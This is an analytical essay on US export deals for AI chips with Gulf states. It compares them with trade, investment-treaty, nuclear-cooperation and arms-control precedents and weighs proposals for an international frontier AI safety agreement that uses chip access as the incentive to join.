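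A most-favoured-nation rule prevents this deal, because A would have to drop the duty on C's cloth too. But A and B can sometimes still gain at C's expense. If B lowers its duty on A's wheat, which C also buys, B imports more wheat, the price rises, and C pays more.

The GATT's other main principle, reciprocity, prevents this. It holds that tariff changes should increase each partner's imports by as much as its exports. A would therefore have to cut its cloth duty when B cuts its wheat duty, and the most-favoured-nation rule would extend that cut to C. C's cloth would then sell for more, offsetting the higher price of wheat. Bagwell and Staiger show that C is no worse off if both rules apply, but that neither the most-favoured-nation rule alone nor a promise to keep C's duty fixed would protect it.

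GATT members don't strictly apply either reciprocity or equal treatment of trading partners. Reciprocity in negotiations is largely a convention, and the agreement allows free trade areas whose members give each other better terms than everyone else. A country can also complain if a partner's lawful action has undermined an earlier concession. The United States did so when the European Community gave tariff preferences to citrus fruit from some Mediterranean countries.

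The published chip deals don't protect early buyers in this way. The UAE is investing in American data centres partly to become the region's centre for AI. Washington can reduce the value of that position by offering the UAE's neighbours better terms. It made its deal with Qatar in November 2026. The UAE lost nothing it had been promised, but it now faces another competitor for the same customers.

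### Do separate deals help or hinder a general one?

Economists have argued since the early 1990s about whether preferential trade agreements, which lower tariffs only for their members, are "building blocks" or "stumbling blocks" for general trade liberalisation. In theory they could be either, and the two best-known tests gave opposite results.

Limão (2006), in *Preferential Trade Agreements as Stumbling Blocks for Multilateral Trade Liberalization*, examined the tariff cuts that the United States made in the Uruguay Round, the worldwide negotiations that ended in 1994. The United States cut its general tariff by less on goods that some country was already exporting to it at a preferential tariff than on other goods in the same industry.

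His explanation is that the United States was granting preferences in exchange for cooperation on other matters, such as drug trafficking and labour standards. If the general tariff is 10% and Colombia pays nothing, Colombian exporters have a 10-point advantage, and Colombia will do a lot to keep it. If the general tariff falls to 4%, the advantage shrinks to 4 points and the United States has less influence over Colombia. A companion paper, *Are Preferential Trade Agreements with Non-trade Objectives a Stumbling Block* (Limão, 2006), looked at American duties set as fixed sums per unit. The agreements left these duties about 33% higher on average, for the affected goods, than they would otherwise have been.

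In *Does Regionalism Affect Trade Liberalization Towards Non-Members?*, Estevadeordal, Freund and Ornelas (2008) studied ten Latin American countries from 1990 to 2001. Using general and preferential tariffs for 100 industries, they tested whether a preferential cut in one year led to a general cut in the next. They controlled for anything that affected a whole country in a given year and for lasting differences between industries.

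In free trade areas, preferential tariff cuts led to general ones. A country that gave one partner tariff-free access in an industry with a 15% general tariff tended to lower that general tariff afterwards by more than three percentage points. The effect did not appear in customs unions, whose members are supposed to charge outsiders a common tariff.

The pattern did not appear in customs unions, as it should have if countries had cut both kinds of tariff because the industry was easy to open. A second test used the tariff cuts of a country's partners to predict its own preferential cuts, which filters out some causes specific to that country. The estimated effect was at least as strong.

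The likely reason is that preferences can make imports more expensive for the country that grants them. Suppose an outsider sells a machine for $100 and a partner sells it for $110. With a 15% duty on both, buyers choose the outsider's at $115 over the partner's at $126.50. If the partner no longer pays the duty, buyers switch to the partner's at $110, and the country as a whole pays foreigners $10 more. A government can correct this by cutting the general duty below 10%.

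Estevadeordal and colleagues suggest several reasons for the different results. Latin American tariffs were higher, so buying from the wrong supplier cost more. Limão studied tariff cuts that countries negotiated in a worldwide round, while the Latin American governments mostly made theirs unilaterally. And the Latin American partners mainly exchanged access to each other's markets, while the United States was often giving access in return for cooperation on other issues.

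The last difference makes the chip deals more like Limão's case. The Gulf states offer investment and military cooperation in exchange for chips, and an exemption from licensing is worth little unless other countries still need licences. The United States therefore has a reason to keep the general restriction even if it stops being useful for security. There is no evidence that this motive shaped the November 2026 rule, which was clearly meant to prevent diversion. But if BIS ever considers dropping the licence requirement for the Gulf, the UAE may object.

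### Terms that countries accept one at a time

Investment treaties are a less encouraging precedent than the GATT. The Hull Rule, named after Cordell Hull, requires a government that takes over foreign property to pay "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation. Developing countries opposed it for decades, and in 1974 they voted together at the United Nations for a weaker standard. Yet many of the same countries signed bilateral investment treaties that gave foreign investors stronger protection than the Hull Rule.

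Guzman (1997) argues in *Explaining The Popularity of Bilateral Investment Treaties* that developing countries faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which each was better off signing regardless of what the others did, even though all would have been better off if none had signed.

Suppose two countries each attract foreign investment worth 5. A country that signs a treaty loses freedom to tax and regulate, which it values at 2, and draws investment worth 4 away from a rival that has no treaty. The table shows what each choice is worth to a country.

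| | The rival refuses | The rival signs |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 7 | 3 |
| Refuse | 5 | 1 |

Each country does better by signing, whatever the other does, so both sign and each gets a payoff of 3 instead of the 5 it would get if neither signed. At the United Nations, countries could vote for the standard they preferred as a group, because none of them would lose an investor by doing so.

This conclusion depends on the treaties mostly moving investment from one poor country to another. If signing also brought each country new investment worth 3, both would end up with 6 and be right to sign. Montt (2007), in *The BIT Generation's Emergence as a Collective Action Problem*, disputes the prisoner's dilemma on other grounds. Countries decided at different times from 1959 onwards and could see what earlier signatories had done. Montt argues that the treaties also became more useful as they spread,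 because investors and governments benefited from a single system. Both theories predict that signing would speed up as more countries joined, so the rush to sign isn't evidence for one over the other.

Guzman's argument applies to chips to the extent that buyers compete with each other. American cloud companies will build a limited number of large data centres in the Gulf, so Saudi Arabia could lose them to the UAE or Qatar. Each government might then promise investments that the three would refuse if they negotiated together. Washington would not have to divide them deliberately, as it would under serial bilateralism. But Montt's argument suggests that if Washington used the same security terms in every deal, each new buyer could benefit by copying the previous buyer's procedures.

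Bilateral investment treaties never merged into a general agreement. The rich countries of the OECD tried to write one in the 1990s but gave up in 1998, leaving thousands of bilateral treaties in place. Signing many similar deals therefore doesn't guarantee a common rule.

### The tariff deals of 2025 and 2026

The United States returned to bilateral tariff bargaining in 2025, this time without extending each concession to other countries. President Trump imposed tariffs on most of the world's countries under a 1977 emergency powers law, then offered lower rates to governments that made a deal.

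Most of these deals were political commitments that Congress did not vote on. The British deal of May 2025 was explicitly not legally binding. The European Union's terms appeared in a joint statement, and a memorandum set out Japan's promise to invest $550 billion. Trump carried out the American side by executive order, so he could change it the same way.

In January 2026 President Trump announced extra tariffs on eight European countries, including Britain and Germany, because they opposed his plans for Greenland, but he dropped the plan within days. The same month he said he would raise the tariff on South Korean goods from 15% to 25%, complaining that South Korea's parliament had been too slow to approve its side of the trade deal.

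Malaysia had less success with a more formal agreement, signed in October 2025, that included a promise to align with American export controls. Thirteen months later BIS put Malaysia on the list of countries that need licences for AI chips.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law does not allow the president to impose tariffs, and the government had to refund importers. By then, trade partners had made promises in exchange for relief from the unlawful tariffs.

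Trump replaced them with a 10% tariff on imports worldwide under a different law, which allows such tariffs for only 150 days, according to AP's *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild tariff wall* (2026). During that period, a country that had refused to negotiate faced the same new tariff as one that had made large promises. The administration meanwhile prepared longer-lasting tariffs under a 1974 law against unfair trade practices. In June it proposed them for sixty economies, according to the Atlantic Council's *Can Section 301 effectively replace IEEPA?* (2026), and in July it announced a 25% tariff on some Brazilian goods.

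The chip deals resemble the tariff deals in form, but they have a firmer legal basis in the Export Control Reform Act, which also exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary court review. American courts are therefore unlikely to remove the licence requirement that gives the Gulf deals their value, or to restore access to a buyer who loses it.

### Where chips differ from tariffs

Trade agreements are meant to open markets, so extending a concession to more countries usually serves their purpose. Export controls, by contrast, restrict which buyers can get chips. Each country that gains easier access is another place from which chips can be diverted, so a clause that extended access automatically would also spread the risk of diversion.

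Under the GATT, a free rider enjoys other countries' tariff cuts without making its own, whereas under export controls, the free rider is a supplier that keeps selling when the others stop, as Huawei would. A general rule on chips therefore depends mostly on the supplier countries, which are far fewer than the 23 countries that had to agree in Geneva.

This concentration makes a rule easier to write but harder for buyers to influence. Every GATT member had a market of its own, so it could offer access to that market in exchange for access to another and withdraw it if the other side cheated. Malaysia, by contrast, has no AI chips to withhold from the United States. Britain could be unenthusiastic about an American trade agreement in the 1930s because only 6% of its exports went to the United States, but a Gulf company that wants to train frontier models has no supplier as good as the American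 ones.

Domestic politics also affects trade agreements and chip controls in opposite ways. After 1945, American exporters helped keep tariffs low because they profited from open markets. Chip makers also profit from open markets, but their pressure weakens the controls. A chip rule would need some other group to defend it, and people who are safer because a chip was not diverted seldom know that they benefited.

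The GATT already covers chip exports in principle. Its most-favoured-nation rule applies to exports as well as imports, so requiring a licence for exports to Malaysia but not to Germany would normally violate it. The United States relies on an exception for national security. China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, and the United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security. The WTO's appeal body has had too few judges to hear cases since 2019, so a losing party can block a ruling by appealing.

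## What does the history of nuclear and arms agreements show?

Nuclear exports are a closer precedent for chips than tariffs are, because the suppliers wanted to sell the technology while preventing some uses of it. The United States began with bilateral deals, as it has with chips, and signed the first nuclear one in 1955. By 1970 the inspections in those deals had become the basis of a treaty that nearly every country has since joined.

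### How reactor deals became a treaty

The United States first tried to keep its nuclear technology secret. A 1946 law barred almost all nuclear cooperation with other countries, even Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949 and Britain followed in 1952. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that governments share nuclear technology for peaceful uses under an international agency. Congress changed the law in 1954 to allow exports to countries that signed an agreement for cooperation.

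While governments spent years setting up the agency, Washington signed its own agreements with individual countries. A typical early agreement let the partner buy a small research reactor and lease a few kilograms of enriched uranium to run it. The partner promised not to use either for weapons, kept records of the fuel and let American inspectors check them. Nuclear officials use the term "safeguards" for such records and inspections, which show that a country uses a controlled technology only as promised.

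Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme also had a Cold War purpose, which Ganapathy (2026), in *US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, describes as keeping developing countries out of the Soviet sphere. Iran got its first reactor, and American fuel for it, through the programme. The reactor still runs in Tehran, and the nuclear programme that began with it eventually led to the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran in February 2026.

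The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957. Its statute required it to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help did not serve any military purpose, according to *Safeguards Related Articles from the Statute of International Atomic Energy Agency*. The statute also let it apply safeguards to a deal between other countries if those countries asked. This power had little effect for several years because the IAEA had no inspection rules until 1961, and the first set covered only small reactors. India and other buyers objected that inspections burdened only countries that had to import, and the Soviet Union sided with them until 1963.

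Once Moscow changed its position, the IAEA's members agreed on fuller rules, and Washington began handing its inspections over to the agency, starting with Japan in 1963. *A List of Bilateral Civilian Interstate* (Keeley, 2024), a catalogue of nuclear cooperation agreements, records the same step for Israel, which signed its deal with the United States in July 1955 and a three-way safeguards agreement with the United States and the IAEA in June 1965.

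Governments first saw IAEA safeguards as a stopgap until they could agree on disarmament, not as a system for inspecting the whole world. But when they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, they had a working inspectorate to build on. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, including what they produced themselves. In return they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. Every member also agreed to export nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons only under safeguards.

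### Why the deals could merge

The early American nuclear agreements were nearly identical, so a country that moved from American to IAEA inspection had little to renegotiate. Investment treaties also had similar terms, but they never merged into a single treaty. The nuclear agreements had the advantage of an organisation that could take over inspections.

The inspectors' work was also easy to transfer, because an Austrian or a Brazilian could measure fuel and compare it with the records as well as an American could. A buyer's government could more easily justify international inspectors at home than inspectors sent by its supplier. Washington wanted customers of other suppliers to face the same checks.

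That last aim took much longer, because one supplier's safeguards did little good when another supplier didn't require them. American officials could inspect Israel's small research reactor but had no right to inspect the larger one that France had helped Israel build at Dimona. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States provided heavy water for it. India promised to use them peacefully but did not have to admit inspectors. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor and called the test peaceful.

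The main suppliers began meeting in London the next year and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It published common guidelines in 1978, but they did not require a buyer to put all its nuclear facilities under safeguards. Congress imposed that condition on American exports the same year, so for a time countries that refused it could turn to West Germany or Switzerland, as Argentina did. The Group adopted the same condition in 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme.

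Existing partners resisted the tighter American terms too. Congress told the president to renegotiate older agreements, and the European Community refused for years to give the United States a say over what it did with American-supplied fuel. Presidents waived the requirement every year until a new agreement took effect in April 1996, 18 years after the law passed.

The Gulf chip deals have a start on common security terms, but no international body could take over the checking from BIS.

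### The 123 agreement, a deal within a rule

Congress sets minimum terms for every major American nuclear deal in Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, so officials call the results "123 agreements". Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a guide from Congress's research service, explain the law's nine criteria for partners without nuclear weapons. The partner must accept that:

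- safeguards on American material and equipment never expire
- the IAEA inspects all its peaceful nuclear activities, whoever supplied them
- it may not use American exports for explosives or any military purpose
- it needs American consent to pass them on
- it must keep them physically secure
- it needs consent to enrich or reprocess the material
- Washington can demand everything back if it tests a bomb or ends its IAEA safeguards

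The other two criteria cover the storage of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and anything the partner builds with sensitive American technology. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. Both can produce material for a power station or a bomb, so most of the arguments are about them.

The president sends each agreement to Congress with an assessment of the proliferation risk. It can take effect unless Congress passes a law against it within 90 days in session. If the president waives any of the criteria, Congress must vote in favour of the agreement. An agreement doesn't oblige Washington to sell anything, and exporters still need licences.

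Within these limits, each government negotiates its own terms, and the UAE accepted more restrictions than the law requires. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009) contains the full text of the UAE's agreement with the United States. The two governments signed an earlier version in January 2009 but reopened it, mainly to add a ban on enrichment and reprocessing in the UAE. No American partner had accepted such a ban in an agreement of this kind before. Before Washington would license any exports, the UAE also had to bring into force the Additional Protocol, which lets IAEA inspectors look for undeclared nuclear activities.

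In return, the United States promised to try to ensure a reliable supply of nuclear fuel and not to withhold its consent for commercial advantage. It also confirmed that the UAE's terms would be no less favourable than those of any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons. If a neighbour gets better terms, the UAE can ask for details and for talks about amending its own agreement, but it doesn't receive those terms automatically, as it would under a most-favoured-nation clause in trade.

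Squassoni (2018) told Congress that some countries want a 123 agreement as the "price of admission" to wider nuclear trade. A South Korean consortium won the contract to build the UAE's reactors, but the design contained enough American technology that the project needed the US government's agreement. The foreign direct product rule gives the US government similar influence over chips made in Taiwan.

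The UAE has therefore made both a nuclear deal and a chip deal with the United States, and the two are very different.

| | Nuclear agreement (2009) | Chip terms (2025–2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum terms | Nine criteria in law | None in law |
| Sensitive activity | No enrichment or reprocessing | No published limit on training models |
| Inspections | IAEA, with American inspectors if the IAEA stops | BIS |
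| If a neighbour gets better terms | The UAE can ask for talks | No published right |
| If the UAE breaks its promises | Washington can end exports and demand material back | Washington can change the regulation or refuse licences |
| Congress | 90-day review | No required review |
| Duration | 30 years | Until BIS changes the rule |

The nuclear agreement gives both sides more to rely on than the chip terms do. The UAE knows what it is allowed to do for three decades, and Washington has a written remedy if the UAE breaks the agreement. But the chip terms took months rather than years to negotiate, and BIS can revise them when Nvidia releases a faster chip.

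### The UAE's terms did not spread

American officials called the UAE agreement the "gold standard" and hoped its neighbours would copy it. But according to Kerr and Nikitin, the Obama administration decided in December 2013 to consider each country individually. Vietnam's 2014 agreement has no ban on enrichment, only a statement in the preamble that Vietnam intends to buy its fuel on the international market.

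The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran keep enriching uranium, which gave the UAE reason to question its own agreement not to. Dawn reported that, according to Representative Ed Royce, the Emirati ambassador had told him that his country "no longer felt bound" by the ban. The embassy replied that the government had not formally changed its position. The promise of equal terms did not cover the Iran deal, because Washington had not signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Iran.

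It may well cover Saudi Arabia. The US and Saudi governments signed a 123 agreement in July 2026, after more than a decade of talks. Washington had long asked for the Additional Protocol and a ban on enrichment, but dropped both conditions, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes the deal. After a two-year joint study, the two governments could agree to allow enrichment in Saudi Arabia, initially up to 5%, which is reactor grade. After a further study, they could raise the limit to 20%. Enriching uranium to 20% takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, which is about 90%.

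The IAEA would make extra checks at sites where the two countries cooperate, in place of the Additional Protocol. The Arms Control Association objects that inspectors would lack the access they need to look for secret facilities elsewhere. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would follow "as soon as possible".

The agreement also conflicts, at least in spirit, with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines. Since 2011 the members have made the Additional Protocol a condition of selling enrichment technology. They will accept suitable interim safeguards approved by the IAEA's board instead, so Washington could argue that its Saudi arrangement qualifies. But the guidelines are not legally binding, and a supplier that stretches them makes it easier for Russia or China to do the same.

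Supporters expect commercial and strategic gains. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promises a multibillion-dollar partnership lasting decades. Ganapathy thinks Washington may also have wanted to stop Riyadh from turning to China. Officials make the same argument for selling chips to the Gulf.

The day after announcing the deal, President Trump wrote that it depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The text he sent to Congress contains no such condition. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) reported on 3 December that the agreement should take effect later that month, although the Democrats who will control the next Congress could make it hard to carry out. The 90-day count starts again if Congress ends its final session before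 the 90 days are over.

Once the Saudi agreement is in force, the UAE will have a good case for asking to revise its own ban on enrichment. Ganapathy expects the UAE and Turkey to react if Saudi Arabia starts enriching uranium. Washington could then lose its strictest nuclear agreement because it gave Saudi Arabia a looser one.

Congress's nine criteria have held as a minimum, while the extra conditions have varied with each negotiation. The Saudi agreement left out the Additional Protocol, despite support for it in both parties. A 2019 law discouraged agreements without the protocol but let the president proceed if he sent a report explaining why, and he did.

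### The exception for India

India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered unfair, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. American law and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines kept it from buying reactors or fuel on normal terms. In 2005 President George W. Bush agreed with Prime Minister Manmohan Singh to change that.

Congress passed a law in 2006 letting Bush waive parts of the Atomic Energy Act for India. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, then 45 countries, also had to agree unanimously, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out for tighter conditions before giving way in September 2008. Congress approved the agreement itself the next month. India put 14 of its 22 existing or planned power reactors under IAEA safeguards, promised to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing and accepted a version of the Additional Protocol.

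The case for the exception was that India would not give up its weapons, so the choice was between inspecting more of its reactors or fewer. India also had a good record of not sharing its nuclear knowledge, unlike Pakistan, whose leading nuclear scientist had sold bomb technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Washington also wanted India as a partner against China.

Critics replied that imported fuel would help India's weapons programme even if every imported kilogram went into a civilian reactor. Suppose a country mines 300 tonnes of uranium a year and its power stations need 250, leaving 50 for weapons. If it imports the 250, it can use all 300 for weapons. Similarly, a company that rents American chips for its commercial work can keep its own for the army.

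The other objection was about fairness and precedent. More than 180 countries had given up nuclear weapons in return for access to nuclear trade, and India got the access while keeping its weapons. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it. China then agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan without seeking an exception from the Group, claiming that an earlier contract covered the reactors.

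No country left the treaty because of the India deal, so the worst predictions did not come true. But the commercial benefits were disappointing. No American company has sold a reactor to India since 2008, according to the Arms Control Association. Other suppliers could use the exception too, and India bought uranium from several of them.

The procedure is the most useful part of the India case for chip policy. Bush had to persuade 44 other governments and win two votes in Congress to favour India, and critics had three years to argue against the exception. BIS needed only to amend a regulation, without public comments, to favour the UAE.

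### Export clubs

Suppliers have also coordinated other sensitive exports through clubs not based on treaties. The United States and its West European allies set up the strictest such club, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), in 1949. Its members kept shared lists of goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc and, later, China. A member that wanted an exception had to ask the others, and any of them could veto the sale.

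The veto applied only to sales that governments knew about. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the controllers. Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials that it was exporting simpler equipment. COCOM found out only because an employee of the trading company that handled the sale reported it. Soviet submarines became quieter, although analysts disagree about how much the machines contributed, since some quiet designs predated them. Congress banned imports from both companies, but the Soviet Union kept the machines.

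COCOM closed in 1994, after the Cold War. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with Russia among its members. Each government decides for itself which sales to allow, and other members cannot veto them. Members tell each other about some of the licences they have refused.

The Wassenaar Arrangement needs unanimity to change its control lists, so one member can block an update. Western officials have complained that Russia has done so since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. This had made Wassenaar a poor place to agree on controls for new technology, where they were most needed. In 2024 the United States and several allies, including Britain and Japan, bypassed it by adopting similar national controls on quantum computers and advanced chip technology.

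The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate export controls, would be a weak forum for AI chips because neither China nor Taiwan is a member. When Washington wanted the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of chip-making machines in 2023, it negotiated with them privately, and both changed their own rules. Three countries could agree faster than forty, but other governments could not read what the three had promised each other, and China could describe the result as American pressure instead of a shared standard.

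### Limits between rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union did not depend on each other for nuclear technology, so they could trade only limits on their own weapons. Each had to be able to check that the other was complying.

| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement (1972) | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Expired in 1977, though both sides kept to it for some years |
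| INF Treaty (1987) | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors at bases and outside missile factories | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Up to 18 inspections a year, data exchanges and notifications | Expired in February 2026 |

SALT I limited launchers because satellites could see silos and submarines but not the warheads inside the missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union both responded by putting more warheads on each missile. The United States put three on each of its 550 Minuteman III missiles, for a total of 1,650 warheads. Qatar's chip deal caps only the number of chips, which creates a similar incentive to put more computing power in each chip.

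Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. A complete ban is easier to check than a limit, since a single missile is proof of a violation. Inspections ended in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles in large numbers.

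The inspections under New START were more demanding. Inspectors could arrive at a base on short notice, pick a missile and count the warheads on it. The parties exchanged data on their forces twice a year and notified each other when they moved or converted a weapon. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, although it said it would respect the limits.

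New START allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two presidents used in 2021, so the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits temporarily, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). By August the two governments were not holding talks on the subject, a source told the newspaper.

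In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that US-Russia arms control talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November Trump, Xi and Putin agreed at a summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). That is a statement of intent, and neither Washington nor Moscow has accepted new limits.

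These bilateral agreements worked while each side had something the other wanted to limit and could detect cheating in time to respond. They covered only two countries, which mattered more as China's arsenal grew. No other country was bound by them or had any right to object when they lapsed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived North Korea's announced withdrawal in 2003 because it still bound its other members.

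### How far does the comparison with chips hold?

The strongest reason to take the nuclear precedent seriously is that a few governments, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, have authority over nearly every step in making the best AI chips outside China. They could agree on common terms of sale, as COCOM's members did, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 members and struggles to agree. This group leaves out China, so foreign buyers could avoid its terms by buying from Huawei, much as Argentina avoided the American terms.

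Safeguards need thresholds that stay meaningful, which nuclear physics makes possible. Since the 1970s, the IAEA has used about 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount roughly needed for one bomb. By contrast, if the computing power used in frontier AI training runs kept doubling every six months, the largest runs would grow about a thousandfold in five years, and a threshold set at today's frontier would then cover many ordinary projects. A 30-year agreement like the UAE's could fix who inspects and what happens after a breach, but the technical limits would need to be revised more quickly. The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the IAEA both update their lists and procedures without renegotiating the treaty.

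Inspectors can find and label chips, as they do nuclear fuel, but counting the chips in a data centre shows only that they are there. Unlike uranium enrichment, AI training can be run over the internet, so a company in Shenzhen can train a model on chips in Malaysia without moving anything. Inspectors would need the operator's own records of who rented the chips and for how long. Nuclear material also leaves traces that inspectors can detect years later, while a finished training run may leave little evidence if the operator deletes its logs.

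Secret sites would be a problem for both universal rules and bilateral deals. Before 1991 IAEA inspectors mostly visited the places that governments had declared, and Iraq hid its weapons programme from them. Inspections of licensed data centres would likewise miss smuggled chips. A cluster of 100,000 GB300s draws about 200 megawatts and is hard to hide, but 760 H100s, the threshold in the November 2026 rule, need only about one megawatt, which a warehouse's power connection could supply.

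Private ownership makes inspection more awkward, but nuclear safeguards offer a useful precedent. In the 1960s West Germany and Japan had growing nuclear industries and feared that IAEA inspectors would pass their commercial secrets to competitors. The safeguards rules that followed the Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore concentrate inspections on the flow of nuclear material at agreed points and require inspectors to protect confidential information. The United States and Britain also offered to open their own civilian plants to the IAEA so that foreign companies would not be at a disadvantage. Negotiators could draw on these arrangements, although a cloud company with thousands of customers has more secrets to protect than a reactor operator, and its customers have privacy rights of their own.

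The remedy for a breach is the hardest part of a nuclear agreement to copy for chips. Under a 123 agreement, the United States can demand the return of its fuel and any plutonium made with it. Under a chip agreement, it could ask for the chips back, but the buyer could keep every model already trained on them and might have copied the weights abroad before anyone noticed the breach. Chip safeguards would therefore have to detect a forbidden training run while it was under way, which for a large cluster could mean within days.

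## What would each approach mean for a binding agreement on frontier AI safety?

No treaty limits how companies train or release frontier AI models. Researchers have proposed several, and most would use access to chips as an incentive for states to join. Governments could also begin with a deal between the United States and China and let other countries join later.

### What an agreement needs

A binding agreement would have to cover every state able to train frontier models, and chip exports help determine which states those are. The chips that the Commerce Department approved for Humain could perform more than 10²⁶ operations within weeks. Each approval of that size can add another state that a future treaty would have to cover.

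Members would also need a common standard. It could use a threshold of computing operations to determine which training runs count, as the EU's AI Act does, but it would also have to specify what developers must do. Their duties might include notifying their government, protecting the model's weights, testing the model and stopping if the results are bad. Members would need a way to verify compliance, because a developer can save months by skipping the tests. States would need a reason to join, since each state's companies bear the burden of its promises while every country shares the benefit.

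Suppose four states can train frontier models. Each has a 2% chance a year that one of its models causes a disaster beyond its borders, and a safety standard would cut this to 0.2%. If all four join the agreement, the chance of at least one disaster is about 0.8% a year. If one stays out, the chance is about 2.6%, and with no agreement it is nearly 8%.

The holdout triples the remaining danger, but the three members have still removed most of the original risk. However, their developers would be waiting for test results while a competitor in the holdout state released its model, and some might move their training there. This would put pressure on the members' governments to relax the standard, and if all of them did, the risk would return to nearly 8%. A developer in the holdout state could also publish its model's weights, and people in the member states could download them.

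### Chips as the reason to join

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a system modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. An International AI Agency would write safety standards and check that countries follow them. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", the states that make advanced chips would refuse to export large quantities of them to any country that failed the agency's checks.

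If Saudi Arabia wanted 100,000 chips, it would first pass a law requiring developers to report and assess training runs above an agreed size. The agency would examine the law and, in time, inspect the data centres. Once the agency was satisfied, any supplier state could allow the sale. If Saudi Arabia later failed a check, it would keep its chips but get no new ones.

The threat would still be serious, because chips age quickly. If the largest training runs keep growing at their recent pace, a cluster that can match them today could manage a run only one-sixteenth the size of the largest in two years. Belfield also points out that few states need to cooperate. Each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, all in the few supplier states.

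The plan's weakest step is getting China to join. Belfield thought an agency made up of American allies, without China, was more likely because of the rivalry between the United States and China, China's objections to the chip controls and fears of espionage. But China has its own frontier developers and its own chips, so the agreement would leave out the state that most needs to be in it. Belfield answered that the plan would at least let China regain access to the controlled chips by accepting checks, which an outright ban would not.

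*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify countries instead of companies or data centres. It would check whether a government had adequate rules for AI developers and enforced them. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

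One proposed model for certification is the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews national controls on money laundering and lists countries that fall short. Banks then treat transactions with those countries as riskier. The UAE was on its "grey list" from March 2022 to February 2024 and tightened its enforcement to get off it. So certification can change the behaviour of a rich state that wants foreign business. It works less well on major powers. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the task force suspended Russia's membership, but its members did not agree to Ukraine's requests to blacklist Russia.

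The import ban is the hardest part of this proposal to carry out. Customs officers can identify a shipment of chips, but they can't tell which software helped design a car part or answer a factory's emails. As more companies use AI, the ban would either cover almost everything an uncertified country sells or depend on declarations that nobody could check. Certifying governments also makes it easier to miss secret projects, because a country with good laws can still have a data centre that operates outside them.

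Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), an essay for the legal website Lawfare, proposes that the United States and its allies commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with other countries, and using export controls to keep outsiders from undercutting them. Poorer countries would therefore have something to gain besides chips. The plan needs rich members to keep giving away valuable benefits for years, and like Belfield's, it starts without China.

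### What has happened to these proposals since

Governments have made little progress towards any of the three. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the American order requiring reports on very large training runs, removing part of the domestic regulation that Belfield's plan was meant to build on. But the EU kept its 10²⁵ threshold, and California passed a law in 2025 that requires developers training above 10²⁶ operations to publish safety frameworks.

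International talks stalled too. At the 2024 Seoul summit, governments said they would work on common risk thresholds before the next summit, in Paris. The Paris summit in February 2025 did not adopt any, and the United States and Britain did not sign its closing statement.

Belfield expected export controls to grow stricter, which would have preserved the option of using them for safety later. Washington has instead tightened some controls and sold exemptions from others. Belfield named the UAE and Saudi Arabia as large chip buyers that lacked effective frontier AI regulation and might resent losing access. Both have since received chips, and the published terms do not require them to adopt such regulation.

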